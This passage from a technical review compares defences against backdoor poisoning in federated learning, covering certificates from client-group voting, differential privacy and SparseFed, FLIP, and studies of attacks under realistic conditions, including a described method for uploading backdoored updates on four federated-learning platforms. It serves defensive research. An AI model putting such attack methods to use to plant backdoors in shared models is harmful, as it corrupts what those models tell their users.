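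The combined defences also require more of the server than CRFL does. The server must inspect individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides, and it needs clean data for retraining. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 images in their standard setting, which was 4 percent of the training data and slightly fewer than the average client held. They suggest such data could come from public sources, volunteers or a trusted client. Dao and colleagues rule out clean data on the server in their tests because they consider it contrary to the privacy federated learning is meant to provide.

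## Certificates obtained by other routes

CRFL's proof tracks the distance between a clean and a poisoned model through training, and in a deep network that distance can grow too quickly for the proof to be useful. Other certificates don't require measuring this distance. Some combine the votes of several models and keep attackers out of most of them. Others add noise, either in every round to mask each client's contribution or to the training data before training starts.

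### Voting over models trained by different clients

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) bases its certificate on the idea that a malicious client can do little harm to a vote among models if it helped train only a few of them. The server draws many random groups of k clients, trains a separate global model with each group, and classifies each input by the models' majority vote.

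*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version in which every client belongs to exactly one group. The server assigns clients to groups by hashing their user IDs, which clients can't change after they register. It also fixes the random seed for training, so a group without attackers produces the same model whatever happens in the other groups.

Suppose 11 groups train 11 models, and 8 of the models label an image "seven" while 3 label it "one". Attackers with a client in two of the groups control at most two models. The worst they can do is turn two votes for "seven" into votes for "one". The result is then 6 to 5, and "seven" still wins. Attackers in three groups could make it 5 to 6, so the prediction tolerates two malicious clients. In general, it tolerates

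m = (n_A − n_B − t) / 2, rounded down

where n_A and n_B are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The argument also works backwards. If a server sees a vote of 8 to 3 and at most two clients are malicious, an honest federation would have chosen "seven" too.

The certificate holds even if the attackers relabel data, edit weights and scale their updates in every round, because the proof treats every model they help train as compromised. The proof doesn't require noise or a convex loss, and the server can train the models with any federated method. Cao, Jia and Gong also proved that, for random groups, no certificate can tolerate more attackers without assumptions about the training method.

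As with CRFL, a certified answer can still be wrong. FLCert's certified accuracy was similar for inputs with and without a trigger, because a small trigger rarely changes a clean model's answer. DOPA's trigger, however, often did change it.

### What the vote costs

With more groups, the method tolerates more attackers, but each model learns from fewer clients. The next table gives FLCert's settings for disjoint groups. The last column follows from the formula and assumes a unanimous vote.

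| Data | Model | Clients | Groups | Clients per group | Most attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Convolutional network | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 249 (25%) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-20 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 9 (9%) |
| Phone sensor readings | Network with two hidden layers | 30 | 15 | 2 | 7 (23%) |
| Reddit posts | Two-layer LSTM | 80,000 | 500 | 160 | 249 (0.3%) |

On MNIST, dividing the clients into disjoint groups gave a certified accuracy of 81 percent with 100 malicious clients out of 1,000. A correct label counted as certified only if it led by about 200 of the 500 votes. Each model learned from only about 120 images, so the result depends heavily on handwritten digits being easy to classify. When the clients' data differed more, certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients was at most 74 percent.

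For random groups, the condition is

p_A − p_B > 2 × (share of all possible groups that contain an attacker)

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, 18.4 percent of groups contain an attacker, so the winner has to lead by more than 36.7 percentage points. Cao, Jia and Gong reported a certified accuracy of 88 percent on MNIST for these numbers, using 500 models. Each client helped to train five models on average.

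Random groups need many models because the server can only estimate the vote shares. With 20 random groups, Cao and colleagues could not certify CIFAR-10 predictions against even one attacker. They allowed a 0.001 chance that any certificate was wrong, which is one in ten million for each of the 10,000 test images. At that level, even a unanimous vote of 20 models proves only that the true share is at least 45 percent, which isn't a majority.

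Voting among models trained on different groups of clients need not require more communication per client than ordinary training. In one MNIST comparison, every client in a group took part in all 100 of the group's training rounds, while ordinary training ran for 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each. Communication per client was the same, and the vote's certified accuracy with 100 attackers was 73 percent. Prediction takes more storage and computation, however, because all 500 models must be stored and run each time.

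Very small groups also weaken secure aggregation. A sum over two clients hides little, and if one of them is malicious and shares its update with the server, the server can work out the other client's update.

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) argues that these votes can't protect federations of many thousands of devices. It assumes that each random group contains 1 percent of the clients, so each attacker lands in 1 percent of the groups. At that rate, 69 attackers are enough to reach half of the groups, after which no vote is safe. This limit is the same for 10,000 clients and for 10 million. But the objection depends on groups growing with the federation. With ten clients per group, the vote could tolerate attackers making up almost 7 percent of a federation of any size. Each model would then have to be useful after learning from only ten devices, which is plausible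 for recognizing digits but much less so for a language model.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. A random training procedure satisfies it for clients if changing one client has little effect on the probability of any outcome E:

P(E) ≤ e^ε × P(E after changing one client) + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), which shares authors with CRFL, uses differential privacy to certify predictions. If changing one client hardly affects which model training produces, it also hardly affects the average prediction.

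In their MNIST experiments, δ was 0.0029 and the most useful ε was about 0.63. Suppose clean training produces a model that gives the attacker's label for some image in 1 percent of runs. By the formula, one malicious client can raise this to at most 2.2 percent, and four to at most 16 percent.

The certificate concerns the average confidence over many training runs. Let F_A be the average confidence in the winning class and F_B the average for the runner-up. One attacker can lower F_A to no less than (F_A − δ)/e^ε and raise F_B to no more than e^ε × F_B + δ. The winner therefore stays ahead if

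F_A > e^(2ε) × F_B + (1 + e^ε) × δ

With several attackers the effects compound, and the prediction is safe as long as their number is below

K = (1/2ε) × log[ (F_A (e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B (e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

For ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, the formula gives these values:

| Average confidence in the two classes | K | Attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1.7 | 1 |
| 97% and 3% | 2.7 | 2 |
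| 100% and 0% | 4.5 | 4 |

Xie and colleagues report a maximum of about four malicious clients out of 200, which matches the last row. The task was easy, since the network only had to tell zeros from ones, and its accuracy was 97 percent. The maximum of four is also calculated as if the average over 1,000 trained models were exact. With their correction for sampling error at 99 percent confidence, K can't exceed 2.3 at this ε, so the certificate covers at most two attackers.

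They also certified robustness against up to four attackers out of 200, with 80 percent confidence, on a version of CIFAR-10 with only aeroplanes and birds. The network had four convolutional layers, and they had pretrained it on CIFAR-100 without privacy noise.

Adding more noise lowers ε, which raises K for a given pair of confidences. But it also makes the models less accurate and less confident, so beyond some point K falls. Fewer attackers could be tolerated when data differed more between clients, for the same reason.

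### Noise on updates and noise on weights

CRFL clips the averaged model and adds noise to its weights. In the privacy method, the server instead clips each client's update to a length S, sums the updates, and adds noise with standard deviation σS to every weight of the sum. In the MNIST experiments, S was 0.7 and 20 clients took part in each round. After the server divides by 20, no client can contribute more than 0.035 to the length of the average update, however much it scales up its own update. The noise on each weight then has a standard deviation of 0.035σ, so it scales with the largest contribution one client can make.

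This is why the attackers are unrestricted. They can edit weights and attack in any round in which the server selects them. CRFL, by contrast, has to assume a scale factor and a single attack round.

The privacy method doesn't need a convex loss because its guarantee doesn't depend on how far apart the models trained with and without an attacker end up. For any given starting model, the noise in a round makes each possible next model almost as likely with an attacker as without one, and the analysis adds up these small differences over all the rounds. Honest training can increase the distance between the two models by any amount without weakening the guarantee, because it changes any given model in the same way with or without an attacker. But each extra round adds to ε, so longer training needs more noise to keep the same ε. The length of the noise vector also grows with the square root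 of the number of weights, as it does in CRFL.

The certificate has three practical drawbacks. The clients must trust the server, because it has to see each update to clip it. They also have to repeat the whole training 1,000 times, although the runs can take place in parallel. Finally, the certificate relies on the privacy of each run, but every run uses the clients' private data again, so the privacy loss adds up. By the simple rule that Xie and colleagues use, 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63 have a total ε of 630, which gives no meaningful privacy protection.

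The paper also analyses a version that protects single training examples. This version assumes that malicious clients follow the training procedure and tamper only with their data. At an ε of about 0.4 on MNIST, it tolerated about 12 poisoned examples in total. The version that protects whole clients tolerated about five attackers, who by the paper's estimate could hold 1,250 poisoned examples between them.

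### SparseFed's limit on the weights

In SparseFed, the server changes only a few of the model's weights in each round. It clips the clients' updates, averages them and adds whatever it left out in earlier rounds, then applies only the k largest entries of the result. Attackers usually try to change different weights from honest clients, so their changes rarely reach the top k.

Panda and colleagues prove a "certified radius" for this method, which is an upper limit on the distance between the poisoned and clean models at the end of training, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. A smaller value is therefore better, and the term means something different from CRFL's radius. The theorem doesn't guarantee any prediction, because two close models can still disagree about an image near the border between two classes.

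The limit is

Λ × (1 + wc)^Λ × (ρ + 2γ)

Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, and w is twice k or the total number of weights, whichever is smaller. The constant c limits how fast any entry of the gradient can change as the weights change. ρ is the size of the attackers' contribution per round, and γ is the size of the part of the update the server leaves out.

Because the proof allows a non-convex loss, the limit grows exponentially with Λ. Panda and colleagues calculate that c is 1/4 for a single-layer network. For their ResNet-9 with 7 million weights and k = 1,000, that value would make 1 + wc equal to 501, compared with 1.75 million without sparse updates. Even with sparse updates, the factor is about 10^27 if Λ is 10. A deep network may also have no usable c.

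The theorem's growth factor also appears to be too small when learning rates are low. For example, a model with a single weight and the loss −w²/2 has c = 1. If it is trained for 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, a constant push of size ρ from the attackers moves the weight by 13,780ρ, but the formula without sparse updates gives a bound of only 10,240ρ. Multiplying the growth round by round gives a factor of (1 + λwc) for each round with learning rate λ, which is larger than the theorem's factor.

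The proof also does not match the clipping rule, because the proof measures the attackers' contribution as a sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), while the server clips the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). In a model with 7 million weights, an update with an L2 norm of 5 can have an L1 norm of 13,000.

Panda and colleagues tested SparseFed on CIFAR-10 in a simulation with 100,000 devices, 2 percent of them malicious, and 100 devices per round. With clipping alone, the attackers got the model to misclassify all 500 images they had chosen. With SparseFed they succeeded on 4.6 percent, and the distance between the clean and poisoned models fell from 73,000 to 31,000. These distances were measured for particular attacks, and other attacks could exceed them. In a test without attackers, accuracy was 90.0 percent with no defence, 87.0 percent when the server changed 50,000 weights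 per round and 79.8 percent when it changed 1,000.

### FLIP's claim to be provable

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) leaves the defence to the honest clients. Each one searches for small patterns that make the current global model misclassify images. It then adds these patterns to its own images, keeps the correct labels and trains on the result. When the server averages the updates, those from honest clients counteract the attackers'. The finished model also gives no prediction when its confidence is low.

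Zhang and colleagues call FLIP a provable defence. Their theorems concern a model with one layer of weights and bound how much the defence changes the loss on triggered and ordinary inputs. If the patterns that honest clients find are close enough to the real trigger, the attack success rate must fall while main-task accuracy stays similar. They argue that, for attacks on training, certifying how a model behaves during training makes more sense than certifying individual predictions.

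But an operator can't check the condition, because only the attacker knows the real trigger. And a proof that the success rate falls doesn't show which predictions are safe. FLIP is therefore better described as an empirical defence with a theory of why it works. In tests with continuous attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it cut attack success rates to around 15 percent, while most of the other defences left them at 100 percent. The paper covers only fixed patches as triggers. The server needs no data of its own and doesn't have to inspect individual updates, which is an advantage in federated learning.

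### Methods that need the training data

RAB is a centralized defence that trains many models on noisy copies of the data. Its proof compares two noisy data sets and does not depend on what happens to the weights. If an attacker changes m training examples by a length of at most d each, the whole data set moves by at most d√m. With σ = 1 and a vote of 90 to 10, the formula for noisy images allows a total change of 1.28, which covers 100 examples changed by 0.1 each but not 200.

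In a federation, the clients would have to add the noise to their own data. Malicious clients could skip this step and change their examples by any amount. Cao and colleagues point out that centralized certificates limit the number of poisoned examples, but one malicious client can poison as many as it likes. Xie and colleagues add that a poisoned local model affects all the others through the global model. FLCert solves that problem by keeping its groups separate throughout training.

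Bound propagation, the method of Sosnin and colleagues, requires training only one model and involves no sampling error. In a federation, each client would have to calculate the range of possible weights from its own data, and the server could not tell whether a client had done so honestly.

Rose and Oprea repeatedly draw a small random sample from the training set, add noise to its features and sometimes its labels, and train a model on it. Most samples contain few poisoned examples, and the noise blurs the ones they do contain.

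Suppose an attacker changes 1 percent of a training set, moving each changed example by a distance of at most 1, and each model trains on 50 random examples. About 39.5 percent of the samples then contain a poisoned example. If the certificate assumes the attacker controls the predictions of all models trained on those samples, the winner needs a lead of more than 79 percentage points. With noise of σ = 1, one poisoned example in a sample can change the probability of any outcome by at most 38 percentage points, and two can change it by at most 52. Averaged over all the samples, the difference is at most 16.5 points, so a lead of 33 points is enough. The actual certificates use a family of measures of this difference and can do better than the one used here.

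The method used 10,000 trained models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In a task limited to ones and sevens, the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by a length of up to 1 but couldn't change labels. The method's certified accuracy was above 45 percent with 2 percent of the training data poisoned, while RAB's was trivial once more than 0.5 percent was poisoned. RAB keeps every poisoned example in every training set, so its noise has to grow with the number of poisoned examples.

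The advantage over sampling alone disappears quickly as the permitted changes grow. On MNIST, it was large for changes of length 1 but almost gone at length 2. Adding noise to the labels helped only in tasks with two classes, because the label is the model's only information about what an example shows.

These results suggest that the extra noise would achieve little against malicious clients, who can change their data without limit. That leaves random sampling, which Cao, Jia and Gong applied to clients instead of examples. The full method would suit federated learning better if trusted software on each device did the sampling and added the noise, so that an attacker could only tamper with the data beforehand.

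### Requirements compared

| Method | Unit protected | Needs a convex loss | Models trained | What the server must know | Largest model certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFL | Examples with limited changes, in one round | Yes | 1 | The attackers' number, timing, scale factors and training settings | Logistic regression |
| Random client groups | Clients | No | 500 | Client identities | Convolutional network on MNIST, two-layer LSTM on Reddit |
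| Disjoint client groups | Clients | No | 15 to 500 | Client identities | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, two-layer LSTM on Reddit |
| Differential privacy | Clients, or single examples | No | 1,000 | Each client's update, to clip it | Four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, two-layer LSTM on tweets |
| SparseFed | The weights, not predictions | No | 1 | Each client's update, and the constant c | None |
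| FLIP | Average attack success, not single predictions | Theory covers one layer | 1 | Nothing about individual clients | None |
| RAB | Examples with limited changes | No | One per noisy data set | All training data | CIFAR-10 classifier |
| Bound propagation | Examples with limited changes | No | 1 | All training data | ReLU networks |
| Sampling with noise | Examples, with or without a limit on changes | No | 1,000 to 10,000 | All training data | CIFAR-10 classifier |

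## Evidence from deployed and production-like systems

In almost all experiments so far, researchers simulated a federation and often chose the rounds in which the attackers took part. In a real federation, the server picks the clients, some devices are slow or lose their connection, and an attacker may control only a tiny share of the clients. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test of how effective known attacks are in a simulation built to resemble real use more closely.

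### Known attacks under more realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on a federation of 100 clients, of which 1 to 10 percent were malicious. In each round, the server picked ten clients at random and combined their updates by plain averaging. They trained a ResNet-18 for 2,000 rounds to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten characters. They trained TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model, for 500 rounds to classify film reviews and news articles, and a simpler network for 500 rounds on one dataset of hospital stays and one of purchases. They ran six attacks on the images and four of these on the other data: DBA, rare inputs, model replacement and Neurotoxin.

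Each attack ran under "ideal" and "practical" conditions. Under ideal conditions, clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. Under practical conditions, their data differed, slower devices did less training, and some updates never reached the server.

Most papers report the attack success rate in the last round, but Chen and colleagues averaged it over the last tenth of the rounds and measured how much it varied. An attack whose success rate alternates between 100 and 20 percent could score 100 percent in the last round, although its average is 60 percent.

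Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to the maximum success rate on many data sets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the data. Rare-input attacks still worked on the hospital records, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower success rates. On the purchase records, DBA did well at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed there too, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10, the film reviews and the news articles.

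Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimate the risk. Their results support this conclusion better for records than for photographs and text. They attribute the weaker attacks partly to random selection. But by their own definitions, the two conditions differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections, so the comparison can't show how much random selection matters.

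The result for model replacement is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues rule out scaled updates as unrealistic, yet they test an attack that depends on scaling and don't give its scale factor. The preprint also omits the triggers, the target labels and the share of poisoned data, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments exactly.

### How many clients an attacker can control

The argument that laboratory attackers are too strong goes back at least to 2021. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that some attacks assumed control of 25 percent of clients, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. It put the realistic maximum at 0.1 percent for attackers who only falsify data and 0.01 percent for those who alter updates, because altering updates requires breaking into each phone's software.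 These limits come from the literature and from discussions among specialists, including at a Google workshop, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google.

They tested attacks that try to lower accuracy on all inputs. The table shows the accuracy they report under plain averaging.

| Data | Clients | No attack | 0.1% falsify data | 0.01% alter updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
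| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

When the server clipped each update to a maximum length, the same proportions of attackers lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. More elaborate defences did no better, and some need far more computation. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences are enough in production.

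The figures for plain averaging are weak evidence of robustness, because each is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. In these tests, an attacker who alters updates could multiply an update by an enormous number and wreck the model in a single round. A high figure may only mean that the model did well before the server picked that attacker. On the handwriting data, with 50 clients per round, the server would pick the attacker only two or three times in 500 rounds. The paper also reports inconsistent accuracy losses for these data. Its introduction gives 2 points from falsified data and 10 from altered updates, while its results section gives about 5 and 2.

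None of these tests measured backdoors. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already planted a working backdoor by controlling only 0.01 percent of Reddit users and scaling up their updates, so a realistically small share of attackers does not by itself prevent backdoors. Clipping updates would stop that attack, but backdoors that target rare inputs have survived clipping, although with larger shares of malicious clients.

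A fixed percentage is also a poor measure of what an attacker can afford. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so 0.01 percent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, while 1 percent of 100,000 phones would cost $25,000. The attacker would also have to pay engineers, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators can keep out large numbers of fake accounts, which smaller operators may find harder than Google does.

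Attackers could also infect existing phones with malware. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue that infected phones could attack without communicating with each other, which would avoid much of the cost of running a coordinated network. Their Gboard example is hypothetical, and their method lowers general accuracy instead of planting a backdoor.

### One attacker per round in a large and a small federation

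If 0.1 percent of a million phones are malicious and the server picks 1,000 phones per round, the expected number of attackers per round is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A federation of 20 clients with one attacker also has one attacker per round if every client takes part. The next table compares both cases with the weakest attacker in the simulation by Chen and colleagues.

| | Million phones | 20 clients | Chen and colleagues |
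|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 1,000 | 1 | 1 of 100 |
| Clients per round | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected attackers per round | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected share of updates that are malicious | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| Rounds without an attacker | 37% | None | 90% |
| Scale factor for one attacker to replace the model | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Times one malicious client takes part in 1,000 rounds | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |

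If the server clips every update to the same length, one attacker can move the average 50 times as far in the small federation as in the large one. Results from 20 clients therefore overstate the influence of a single phone among a million. Even in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the same malicious client takes part 100 times as often as a phone in the large federation would.

About 63 percent of the large federation's rounds contain at least one attacker, but CRFL's proof covers an attack in only one round. The attackers might attack only once, but the server can't assume that they will. Voting over 500 disjoint groups of clients gives a certificate that holds however many rounds are attacked, but it tolerates at most 249 malicious clients, and the large federation has 1,000. If only 0.01 percent of the federation's clients were malicious, there would be 100, which the method can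 tolerate if the vote is close to unanimous.

The small federation resembles a consortium of hospitals or banks, where all members usually take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They tested false data from some of the members' customers or patients and found no effect, even under plain averaging, but they did not test a dishonest member that alters its updates. The disagreement about consortia is therefore over whether a member would attack or let an intruder in. If either happened, one attacker among 20 members would be plausible.

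### Attacks on federated-learning software

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested practical systems more directly in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, giving the attacker control of a single client. Like Neurotoxin, their attack trains rarely changed weights, but only those that respond much more to triggering inputs than to ordinary ones.

One of the tasks was to detect eye disease with ten clients, about the size of a small hospital consortium. Ten rounds after the attack, the attack's success rate was above 88 percent on this task and on three others, which had 10, 51 and 100 clients. In the round of the attack, main-task accuracy fell by about 2.6 points on eye disease. On face recognition, where each person's photographs belonged to only one client, it fell by 21.4 points, which an operator could easily notice.

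Shi and colleagues also attacked four software platforms for federated learning, using loan records. In FATE and PaddleFL, each client runs its own training code, so the researchers replaced that code with the attack. In TensorFlow Federated and PySyft, the server directs the client's training step by step, so the researchers copied the model, paused the upload, trained a backdoored version separately and uploaded that instead. The attack's success rate was above 93 percent on all four platforms. It added less than 30 seconds, while the servers typically wait up to two minutes for a client.

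These were tests of the platforms' software, not attacks on services with real users. They show that server-controlled training doesn't stop someone who controls the client's computer, but not that one phone could backdoor a model trained on a million phones. The method needs to observe the global model repeatedly, and one phone would receive it only about once in 1,000 rounds. A thousand cooperating phones could pool their observations, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

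Shi and colleagues' results on clipping partly support Shejwalkar and colleagues. On handwritten characters, attackers with 1 percent of the clients reached almost 100 percent success without a defence, but needed 10 percent of the clients when the server clipped each update. Shi and colleagues accept that this requirement may limit backdoors in large federations.

The eye-disease experiments also tested the clipping and noise used in differential privacy. A little noise lowered the attack's success rate by only 1 to 4 percent, while enough noise to stop the attack greatly reduced main-task accuracy. This trade-off should be better in a large federation. With 1,000 clients per round instead of ten, the noise in the average update is a hundredth as large. One attacker's clipped update shrinks by the same factor, so the noise hides it just as well but does less damage to the model.

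### What operators run

Chen and colleagues compared the features of 14 federated-learning platforms, nine of them from industry. All 14 offer federated averaging, but 11 list no defence against poisoning. The other three, IBM's platform, Alibaba's platform and Flower, which came from academia, offer Krum. Alibaba's platform and Flower also offer Bulyan. Twelve platforms support differential privacy. Its clipping and noise can also weaken backdoors, but an operator has to switch it on and choose how much noise to add.

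A list of software features is only indirect evidence about deployments. Chen and colleagues doubt that attackers could hide scaled updates, partly because more than half of the industrial platforms lack secure aggregation. That inference would have been wrong at least for Gboard, because Google has used secure aggregation to train Gboard's language models, even though Chen and colleagues list none for TensorFlow Federated, Google's public simulator.

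In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that applications used in practice, citing systems from Google, Apple, IBM and WeBank. This account is second-hand and predates Google's move to training Gboard's models on protected server hardware.

None of the 14 platforms lists a robustness certificate as a security feature, and neither paper names a deployment that computes one. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite accuracy and memory as obstacles. In their comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, accuracy was 86.6 percent with plain averaging, 74.2 percent with voting over groups of clients, and 64.1 percent with CRFL. Clipping each update did not reduce accuracy. An operator who already uses differential privacy could obtain a certificate from it, but only by repeating the training many times.

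### Why a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence

Shejwalkar, Chen, Shi and their colleagues all rely on simulations or software tests rather than recorded attacks on live systems. The lack of a known case would be strong evidence of safety only if operators usually discovered backdoors and published what they found.

If a backdoor's trigger is rare, the few wrong answers it causes look like ordinary mistakes, and an operator who notices them may be unable to trace them to an attack. Outside researchers can't easily check for such attacks because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues note, the data from real federations are proprietary.

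As a hypothetical example, if attackers had backdoored 20 systems, and operators discovered one backdoor in ten and disclosed half of those, each backdoor would have a 5 percent chance of becoming public. The chance of no public report would then be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

A lack of reports could also mean that few people have tried. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone able to take over enough phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords, committing advertising fraud or demanding ransoms. Their argument is a good reason to expect few attacks for profit, but it applies less to an attacker who wants to change what a particular model tells its users.

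Operators could get better evidence by attacking test copies of their own systems. Chen and colleagues recommend testing with the operator's actual client population and selection rules, and watching for unstable accuracy as well as low accuracy. Such tests would show which known attacks work under real conditions, even if no outsider has tried them on that system.
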